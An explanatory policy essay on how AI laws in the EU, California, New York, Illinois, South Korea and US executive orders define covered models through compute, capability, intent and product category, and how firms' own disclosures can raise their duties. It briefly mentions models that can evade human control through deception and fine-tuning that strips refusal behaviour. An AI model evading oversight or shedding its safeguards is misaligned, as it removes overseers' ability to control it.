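# How legal definitions of covered AI systems can penalize firms that name their own risks

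## How does a law decide which AI systems it covers, and where do a firm's own words come in?

Governments have started to write laws specifically about artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar statutes. Each of these laws contains a *scope definition*, the part of a law or voluntary framework that fixes which systems or firms it covers. A covered firm may have to test its models, publish documents about them, and report accidents, and it may be fined if it doesn't. Other firms have no obligations under that law, even if they sell something very similar.

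Lawmakers find it hard to define which AI systems a law covers. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) surveyed existing definitions of "artificial intelligence", found that they do not meet the most important requirements for a legal definition, and argued that lawmakers should not use the term to set a law's scope. Vague definitions also cost firms money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a firm that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may overcomply out of caution, or may undercomply by accident and be punished.

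A *trigger* is the fact that brings a system under a rule. It can be an amount of computation, a test result or a sentence in an advertisement. The advertisement is a stranger basis for a legal duty because the firm chooses what it says. *Self-description* here means whatever a firm writes or says about its own system in marketing, documentation, risk reports, policy papers or filings. If two firms sell the same system and only the one that openly describes its dangers ends up with extra duties or restrictions, those burdens are the *cost of candor*. A firm that expects them has a reason to write less.

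### Four bases for coverage

Most legal definitions of covered AI systems are based on how much computation went into a model, what it can do, what its maker intends it for, or what kind of product it is.

A *compute threshold* covers models whose training took more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The law calls a firm that trains such a model a "frontier developer" and gives it heavier duties if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

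A *capability threshold* covers models that can do a specified dangerous task or that score above a set level on a test of it. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The accompanying framework is voluntary.

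The EU classifies AI systems as "high-risk" mainly by their providers' stated intent. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a system can be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including the administration of justice and access to education. Most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Product categories are the most familiar way to define what a law covers, since laws on cars and toys use them too. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes American state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making.

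*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies legal definitions differently, using five mechanisms: a written description, a quantitative threshold, the context of use, official designation, and the type of content a system produces. It puts training compute under "capability". It makes sense to separate compute from capability here, because a firm can calculate its training compute without judging whether a model is dangerous, but somebody has to test the model to learn what it can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, also describes thresholds based on the developer (such as its headcount) and on impact (such as the number of users). Laws can also combine criteria, as SB 53 does with compute and revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose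 model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after weighing its benchmark scores, its number of users and several other criteria.

### Who decides

Somebody has to apply the definition to a particular system, and that can be the firm, the government or an outside tester.

*Self-classification*, where a firm decides for itself whether its system falls under a rule, is inexpensive and common. Under SB 53, the developer makes the initial determination by adding up its own FLOP, and the statute includes no step for an agency to certify the total. *The California Report* warns that a policy can fail through "widespread null compliance" when regulated firms alone determine whether they are in scope, and cites an earlier AI rule in New York as evidence. Null compliance means that a firm does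 nothing visible, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule or exempt from it.

Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems it covers, in consultation with other officials, though the order leaves it to developers to bring their models forward. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

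Outside testers rarely decide scope. Under the AI Act, independent certifiers called notified bodies check whether a system meets the requirements after someone else has classified it as high-risk. But there is some support for involving outsiders in classification. *The California Report* notes that they could reproduce a developer's risk evaluations to confirm its classification. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

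Who decides whether a system is covered directly affects a firm's incentive to be candid about its risks. An agency with no engineers and no access to the model has to rely almost entirely on the firm's risk report, whereas an agency that can run its own tests has little need of it.

### Three ways a firm's words can matter

A law can make a firm's description of its own system part of its definition of covered systems. The clearest case is the term "intended purpose" in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, in "promotional or sales materials and statements", and in the technical documentation. A regulator therefore has to read the provider's sales materials to determine a system's intended purpose.

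A firm's statement about its system can also be evidence that the system meets a definition that doesn't mention such statements. If a rule covers models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, it applies to any model with that ability, whatever anyone publishes. But a published test result proves the ability to a regulator who might otherwise never have known about it. A rival laboratory or a government could supply the same proof, but the firm's own test may be the only one anybody has run. In that case, publishing the result has nearly the same effect as if the definition itself depended on the firm's statement.

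A firm's own words can also determine what the law requires of it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the firm assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The statute lists ten topics for the framework but leaves most of the substance to the developer. The developer must then comply with what it wrote, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Two firms under the same statute can therefore have different legal duties, depending on what they wrote in their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and has public bodies verify the results.

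Being sued over a statement is a different matter. SB 53 separately forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An accurate statement doesn't violate that ban, but it can still add duties where self-description serves as element, evidence or content. People do confuse the two. In the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the statute, one reader objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, since saying nothing is safer still. The summary's author answered that the same law requires large developers to publish risk assessments, so they cannot stay silent altogether. The reader may well be right about the incentive, but it comes from fear of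 litigation and doesn't change the scope of the law.

### The same-system test

One can test whether a rule penalizes candor by changing only the description of a system and checking whether the duties change.

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* that the Act provides no auditable criterion for when two systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. In one of his cases, a vendor offers two airport face-recognition systems with the same underlying models and accuracy, but one is faster and much more expensive. Officials call them the same system, and the vendor disagrees. Ferrario proposes treating a system's intended function as part of its identity, along with the standards it has to meet in its setting and how well it meets them.

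If he is right, a firm that rewrites its statement of purpose has made a different system. The test then seems to fail for any rule based on intent, because nothing has stayed fixed. To avoid this, the test has to treat systems as the same when they share the same trained model, the same surrounding software and safeguards, and the same access for customers. This definition deliberately leaves out purpose. As a result, the test can detect a difference in duties but cannot, by itself, show that the difference is unfair.

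Suppose two invented firms, Larkfield and Morrow, have trained identical models, each with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each firm has revenue of $900 million, and their customers behave alike. Larkfield discloses in an eighty-page risk report that its model found exploitable flaws in widely used software, that some schools use it to rank applicants, and that some lonely users treat it as a friend. Morrow publishes a product page that offers "a fast, helpful assistant for work and study". Everything in Larkfield's report is also true of Morrow's model.

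Both firms exceed the compute threshold and are large frontier developers under SB 53. Neither Morrow's web page nor Larkfield's report affects whether the firm is covered. Compute rules can still treat similar systems unequally. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, observes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules, because developers can reach the same ability with much less training compute. That defect is unrelated to candor. But once both firms are covered, their own words can affect their obligations. If Larkfield's safety framework contains a firm promise to withhold a model that reaches a certain danger level, and Morrow's contains only general language, Larkfield has more obligations.

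**Capability.** The result depends on who decides and what evidence they use. If a government runs the same benchmark on both models, either both pass the threshold or neither does. If officials rely on what firms have published, they will find Larkfield's software flaws but nothing about Morrow. The voluntary US framework falls between these cases because it applies a common benchmark to any model a firm submits, but firms may choose not to submit one. The same issue arises with the US government's restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026, since Anthropic had publicly warned about what its models could do.

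**Stated intent.** Suppose both firms add a line to their terms of service that forbids use in school admissions. Whether such a line keeps a system out of the high-risk class is unsettled. *Regulating AI Agents* summarizes draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses across all relevant materials. A bare disclaimer fails where those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Larkfield's report indicates exactly that, and Morrow's page is silent. If a regulator counts the risk report among the relevant materials, Larkfield's disclaimer fails while Morrow's may hold. (The duties themselves do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.)

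When a law covers a product category, its reach depends on how the category is drafted. A companion-chatbot law would cover both models if it applied to any system able to keep up a friendship with its user. If it applied only to systems *marketed* as companions, it would cover neither until a firm advertised its model as one. Some categories that look purely technical also depend on intent. The AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one "for the purpose of" inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so regulators look to the provider's materials to determine the purpose.

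The law is sometimes justified in giving two firms different duties. If Morrow's page instead invited schools to rank applicants with its model, while Larkfield sold only to software companies, Morrow should owe more than Larkfield. Schools would buy the product because of that page, and children would win or lose places as a result. The claim is evidence of how the model will be used, and it also helps bring that use about. Larkfield's finding about software flaws is different, because both models can find such flaws and publishing the finding did not create that ability. An extra duty is therefore easiest to defend when a firm incurs it by telling customers what to use a system for, and hardest to defend when a firm incurs it by reporting what it discovered the system could do.

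Larkfield's remark about schools, in the original example, is both a warning and true information about use. A regulator who acts on it will impose duties that Larkfield probably ought to have, given what its customers are doing. The problem is that Morrow has no such duties, even though its customers are doing the same thing. The remedy would be to cover Morrow too, and exempting Larkfield would make matters worse.

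## Do compute thresholds keep a firm's words out of the decision?

Larkfield and Morrow, the two invented firms with identical models, had the same status under California's compute threshold, although only Larkfield had published anything about danger. Compute thresholds are appealing in large part because a firm can't change how much compute it used by describing its model modestly. But firms count their own compute, and the EU lets a firm above its main threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. What a firm says about its model can therefore still affect its duties in both places.

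### The thresholds and who hears about them

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps to identify a "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can competently do many different tasks. The AI Act gives no number for this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) on a large amount of data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

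The EU AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, in Article 51. A model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk.

The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed a similar law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in integer arithmetic.

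Law firms disagree about one detail of the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the three states the same thresholds. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The original RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, contained that condition, so Skadden may be describing the text before its amendment. The condition could make little difference in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed, which costs roughly $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But firms could dispute whether they meet a cost condition, because a company that owns its chips can assign a lower cost to each hour than one that rents them.

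South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people, so a firm's own account of its risks may still influence whether the system is covered.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Who counts | Who receives notice |
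|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (guidelines) | Generates text, speech, or images or video from text; does many kinds of task | Provider | Nobody automatically; the EU's AI Office can request the model's documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (statute) | Provider may argue against the classification | Provider | European Commission, within two weeks |
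| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | No separate notice of the compute total |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million; possibly also $100 million in compute costs | Developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services, from large developers |
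| Illinois (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million | Developer | State emergency management agency, from large developers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Advanced technology and serious potential effects on people | Developer | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The revenue condition is even harder for a firm to avoid by choosing its words carefully than the compute one, since a company of that size keeps accounts that others can inspect. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that a committee of the state legislature proposed a $100 million limit in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and that the bill's September version raised it to $500 million. A start-up with rich investors and little revenue can therefore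 train a very capable model and have only the lighter duties, whether or not it has warned anyone about the model.

Unlike California, New York and Illinois will keep records of large developers. The New York bill requires large developers to file disclosure statements, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, has similar provisions and requires the agency to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list helps with the null compliance problem, because outsiders can see which developers are not on it. But the statement is only required to include names, offices, owners and contacts, not the compute total, although the agency can require more. A firm that decides it is below the threshold files nothing, and the agency would need some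 other reason to suspect it.

### How a firm counts its own compute

Developers commonly estimate the compute for training a language model with this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For every token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

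Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and well below California's. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those P must count only the parameters used.

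A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. Training the larger model would take 50,000 H100s about eight weeks at half their peak speed, so a firm could hardly do it unknowingly.

Outsiders can also use these methods, but only if the firm publishes the necessary figures. In the annex to its guidelines, the Commission estimates the compute of eight small models, and for two of them it took the chip-hours from the developer's model card, a public summary of a model. A firm that keeps its parameter and token counts secret has the same legal duties as one that publishes them, but it is less likely to get caught if it undercounts. Compute thresholds can therefore still put a more open firm at a disadvantage, although the firm is disclosing the size of its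 model and doesn't have to admit that the model is dangerous.

EU providers have some latitude in estimating compute. The Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, for a model that really took 1.2 × 10^25. Two providers with identical models might therefore end up on opposite sides of the threshold because their estimates differ, but neither would gain anything by keeping quiet about risks.

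The Commission also had to decide which computation to include. Generating private synthetic training data counts, even for samples the provider discards. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Providers may also leave out model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since these diagnose a model without improving it. Excluding these tests is good drafting, because counting them would give a provider just under the threshold a reason to test less.

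The American definitions are much shorter. The Illinois definition includes compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no error margin and no mention of synthetic data or testing. It also seems to leave open whether a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model must count the compute used to train the original.

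The lower EU threshold has an exception for narrow models. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. The exception depends on what the model can do, so a provider can't claim it merely by calling its product a transcriber. But the provider will usually be the first to find out if the transcriber can also write computer code, and it would lose the exception by saying so. The rule therefore slightly penalizes candor, even though it appears to be purely numerical.

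### Arguing against the classification

Article 52 of the AI Act gives providers a much more direct chance to avoid coverage through how they describe their models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due months before the model exists. The notice must include the estimated total and how the provider calculated it.

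The provider may include with this notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the systemic-risk class and the extra duties end. This gives providers a reason to make their models look weak or harmless.

The guidelines limit what a provider can gain from a rebuttal. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and has to compare the model with the most advanced ones using actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the compute threshold. That makes a rebuttal nearly hopeless for the original Larkfield and Morrow, whose models used twenty times the threshold amount. A provider can't rely on its safeguards either, because the Commission believes a model with good safeguards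 still has systemic risks that need managing. The provider's duties also continue while the Commission considers its arguments.

These rules deal well with empty reassurance but do less about a provider that avoids finding out what its model can do. Suppose Larkfield and Morrow had each trained the smaller model from the example above, with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield tests it for cyberattack skills before notifying the Commission and finds that it performs close to the best models available. Morrow runs only a few general benchmarks, on which the model looks mediocre. Under the guidelines, providers should include the capability information "available to them at the time of notification", so Larkfield would have to include a damaging result that Morrow doesn't have. If the Commission relied on these two files alone, it could keep Larkfield's model in the systemic-risk class and release Morrow's.

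The Commission doesn't have to rely on the provider's account. It can reverse an acceptance if it learns that the provider's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The guidelines leave open whether information is "incomplete" because the provider never ran an obvious test. It seems to me that this is the most important question for candor, and the Commission could settle it by naming the tests that every rebuttal must include.

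However, a provider that wants the exemption has to tell the Commission that its model is well behind the leaders, while its sales staff are probably telling customers the opposite, and the Commission can see the provider's advertisements. For firms that compete on raw ability, this conflict may discourage understatement more than the threat of a fine does.

There seems to be no public report of a provider trying the rebuttal, but that is weak evidence that nobody has. Providers send notifications through a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so an attempt could succeed or fail without outsiders hearing about it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a model clearly above 10^25 FLOP were missing from the list, its provider might have rebutted successfully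 or might have failed to notify the Commission.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked for themselves whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so a provider whose model leaves that class gets some immediate relief from scrutiny as well as from the duties.

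### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that they cover the wrong models. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that using compute costs to flag risky models could cover harmless systems and miss smaller ones that pose real risks. An industry group has an interest in narrower rules, but regulators concede much of the point. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also acknowledges possible future risks from smaller systems, and recommends that later safety laws consider more than computing power.

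Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a bigger one, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the bigger model is the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student has 2 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, a tenth of which the bigger model wrote. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider must add the compute the bigger model used to write its share of the private training text, which is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP (two operations per parameter for each token, since writing text doesn't adjust the parameters). But under the Commission's guidelines, it can ignore the compute used to train the bigger model. The total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, although the student may have picked up some of the bigger model's most worrying skills. If the bigger model had written all the text,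 that alone would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student over the threshold.

The original RAISE bill closed this gap by including in its definition models distilled from a frontier model. But coverage then depends on where a model's training data came from, which is much harder for outsiders to check than the size of a data center.

Fine-tuning causes a related problem. A small amount of additional training can give a model a new specialty or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, while barely changing the model's total training compute. A model may also do better when it spends more computation on each question, working through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but computation during use doesn't count as training. These techniques, along with the gains in training efficiency that Maldonado describes, make a fixed number of FLOP a less and less reliable measure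 of what a model can do.

I think the objection is right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but that is only a weak argument against compute thresholds when the concern is candor. The threshold misses a dangerous distilled model and covers a harmless very large one regardless of what their developers publish.

Defenders of a compute threshold can also point out that a developer can estimate compute from a few numbers it already has. It can do this before training begins, when nobody has yet discovered anything alarming to publish or hide. California's legislators cared about this. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 draft bill set out what the attorney general would have had to consider when updating the definition of a large developer. This included, among other things, whether a firm could tell before training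 that the law would apply to it, and how simple that would be to determine.

The same draft required a large developer to explain how, "if at all", it excluded some of its models from its safety protocol because they did not pose material catastrophic risks. This would have given firms' words more weight, since a developer could have reduced its obligations by concluding that its own model was safe. By September, California legislators had dropped that provision and limited the bill to models above the compute threshold, a cruder definition that leaves developers less room for argument.

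A fixed threshold has the disadvantage that somebody has to keep it up to date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold the year before to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new act of parliament.

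If the Commission waits to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its decisions will depend more on what firms say. Its standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises with the best models, and a provider can win an exemption by showing that its model no longer matches them. As the best models improve, more providers will cross the fixed threshold with models that are clearly less capable, and more of them will have a reasonable case for an exemption. The Commission would then have to decide many of these cases by weighing what providers say about their own models, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

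## When the trigger is a dangerous capability, who decides that a model has it?

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it covers models that a compute threshold misses, such as a small distilled model that has picked up a larger model's skill at breaking into computers. But a data center's records don't show a model's skills the way they show FLOP, so somebody has to give the model tasks and count how many it completes. The developer is nearly always the first to do this, often before anyone outside the firm has access to the model.

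### One model, two scores

Suppose a law covers any model that can complete at least half of a set of 100 hazardous tasks, such as finding a way into a protected server. Two invented firms, Larkfield and Morrow, have identical models and run the tests themselves. Larkfield tests thoroughly and finds that its model completes 60% of the tasks, while Morrow tests lightly and finds that its model completes 35%. The law then covers Larkfield but not Morrow.

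Neither firm has to cheat to get these results. Language models answer with some randomness, so a model can fail a task once and complete it on another attempt. Suppose this one always completes 30 of the tasks, never completes another 30, and succeeds at each of the remaining 40 on one attempt in eight. Morrow allows one attempt per task, so its expected score is

30 + 40 × 1/8 = 35

Larkfield allows ten attempts and counts a task as complete if any of them works. The chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%, which gives an expected score of

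30 + 40 × 0.74 ≈ 60

The expected score is just under 50 with five attempts and about 52 with six. Coverage depends on whether the tester stops after five or six, and the law in this example lets the firm choose.

Testers make many other choices that affect the score. They decide how long the model can work on a task, which software tools it gets, and whether to first train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers call this effort to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and it takes money and skilled staff. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester didn't try very hard.

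Light testing is cheaper for Morrow, and under this law it also keeps the firm free of duties. Larkfield takes on those duties before it publishes anything, because it found out what its model can do. If the law also required firms to report their scores honestly, both would comply and the result would be the same.

### Definitions that relied on the developer's judgment

The best-known American definition based on capability comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in a wide range of contexts, and either shows "high levels of performance" on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modifications. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological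 or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

The definition usefully included what a model could easily be modified to do, so a firm couldn't escape it by testing only the version with safeguards that customers see. But the order did not specify what score counted as "high levels of performance", which tasks to test, or who should run the tests. Larkfield's 60% might count as a high level, and Morrow could say in good faith that its 35% did not.

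The order avoided this problem by adding a second definition based on training compute, which the Institute for Law & AI calls complementary to the first. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, firms had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data. In practice, compute determined who had to report, and the capability definition mostly explained why the government wanted the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

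California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered very large models, but its early drafts included a "limited duty exemption". According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an online analysis broadly favorable to the bill, a developer could avoid most of the duties by ruling out that its model had a hazardous capability and filing its reasoning with the state. The developer had to leave a safety margin, allow for later modifications to the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

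This exemption reversed the default in the invented law, which leaves a model out until a test shows that it is dangerous. SB 1047 would have covered a large model until its developer could show that it was not dangerous. That is an improvement, because a firm could not have avoided coverage by running no tests, as it can under the invented law.

Weak testing would still have helped a developer. Morrow could have tried to claim the exemption with its score of 35%, while Larkfield could not have with 60%. The threat of a perjury charge wouldn't have stopped Morrow, since it believed its own number. The outcome would have depended on whether the state had people able to notice that one attempt per task is a poor test. The EU's rebuttal procedure has the same weakness, although the provider's duties continue until it persuades the Commission. California's legislators removed the exemption by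 amendment before they passed the bill.

### Designation by the European Commission

In the EU a regulator can start the process, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The model's capabilities or impact have to match those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
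- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses there have registered to use it
- the number of registered end users

None of these criteria depends on what a provider says about danger. Larkfield's report and Morrow's product page don't change the parameter count or the number of customers, and the Commission can run benchmarks on both models if it gets access. On paper, this design passes the same-system test.

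Its weakness is in how a case begins, because the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice a model first. A panel member could write an alert about Larkfield's model largely by quoting Larkfield, but would have to do the research to write one about Morrow's. The Commission would apply the same standard to both firms but might reach Larkfield a year earlier.

Annex XIII also doesn't weight its criteria, and the only number it gives is the 10,000 businesses. A provider below the compute threshold therefore can't predict whether the Commission will designate its model. If the Commission does, the provider can ask it to reassess the designation, but only after six months and with detailed new reasons.

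### A classified test run by an intelligence agency

The United States has gone further in taking measurement away from developers, at least for cyberattack skills. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the June order on covered frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmark and set the threshold. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide whether a model meets that threshold.

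The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Read literally, it means the director determines the threshold, but Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes this to include the final decision on whether a particular model meets it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

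The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

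A developer can decline to take part, but it can't opt out of having the NSA measure its model, according to Breaking Defense (2026), a defense news site. The site adds that the agency might not tell developers its results, since the order requires sharing them only "as appropriate". It quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who warned that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all".

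Suppose Larkfield asks the government about its model during development and Morrow does not. The NSA tests Larkfield's model, finds that it crosses the capability threshold, and invites the firm to provide access before release. Morrow releases its model on schedule. The NSA can then open an account like any other customer, run the same benchmark, and reach the same result, but by then a framework for access before release is of little use. Although the test treats both models identically, asking for it before release is voluntary, so Larkfield's candor exposes it to a delay that Morrow avoids.

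Designation might also benefit a developer. The order directs officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models, where appropriate. A firm that wants those customers may welcome government certification that its model is among the strongest, and might even test the model harder to show that it qualifies.

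Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, wrote in October that the administration had not released the framework publicly. That left it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether firms that warned about their models received more attention than firms that did not.

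The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Conner still calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Developers who saw this will think carefully before refusing a voluntary request.

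Calling this "licensing" may overstate the protection developers have. An applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal. Here the threshold is secret, and under a standard clause the order creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that believes the NSA has misjudged its model would have to find grounds for a challenge in some other law.

### Two proposals for a federal statute

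A statute could replace these arrangements with published rules. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills with the EU's law, warns that disagreements about definitions and scope have often delayed legislation, and the two main federal proposals of 2026 differ on both.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Anthropic showed its own draft bill to congressional offices, and Politico published the draft in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the draft translates ideas from the company's policy framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand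 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic (2026) published that framework in June. It gives specific figures for scope, but the draft's figures may differ.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework (June) and draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP (framework) |
| Size of firm | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending (framework) |
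| Changes to the thresholds | The Commerce Department can only raise them | An agency reviews the criteria every year (framework) |
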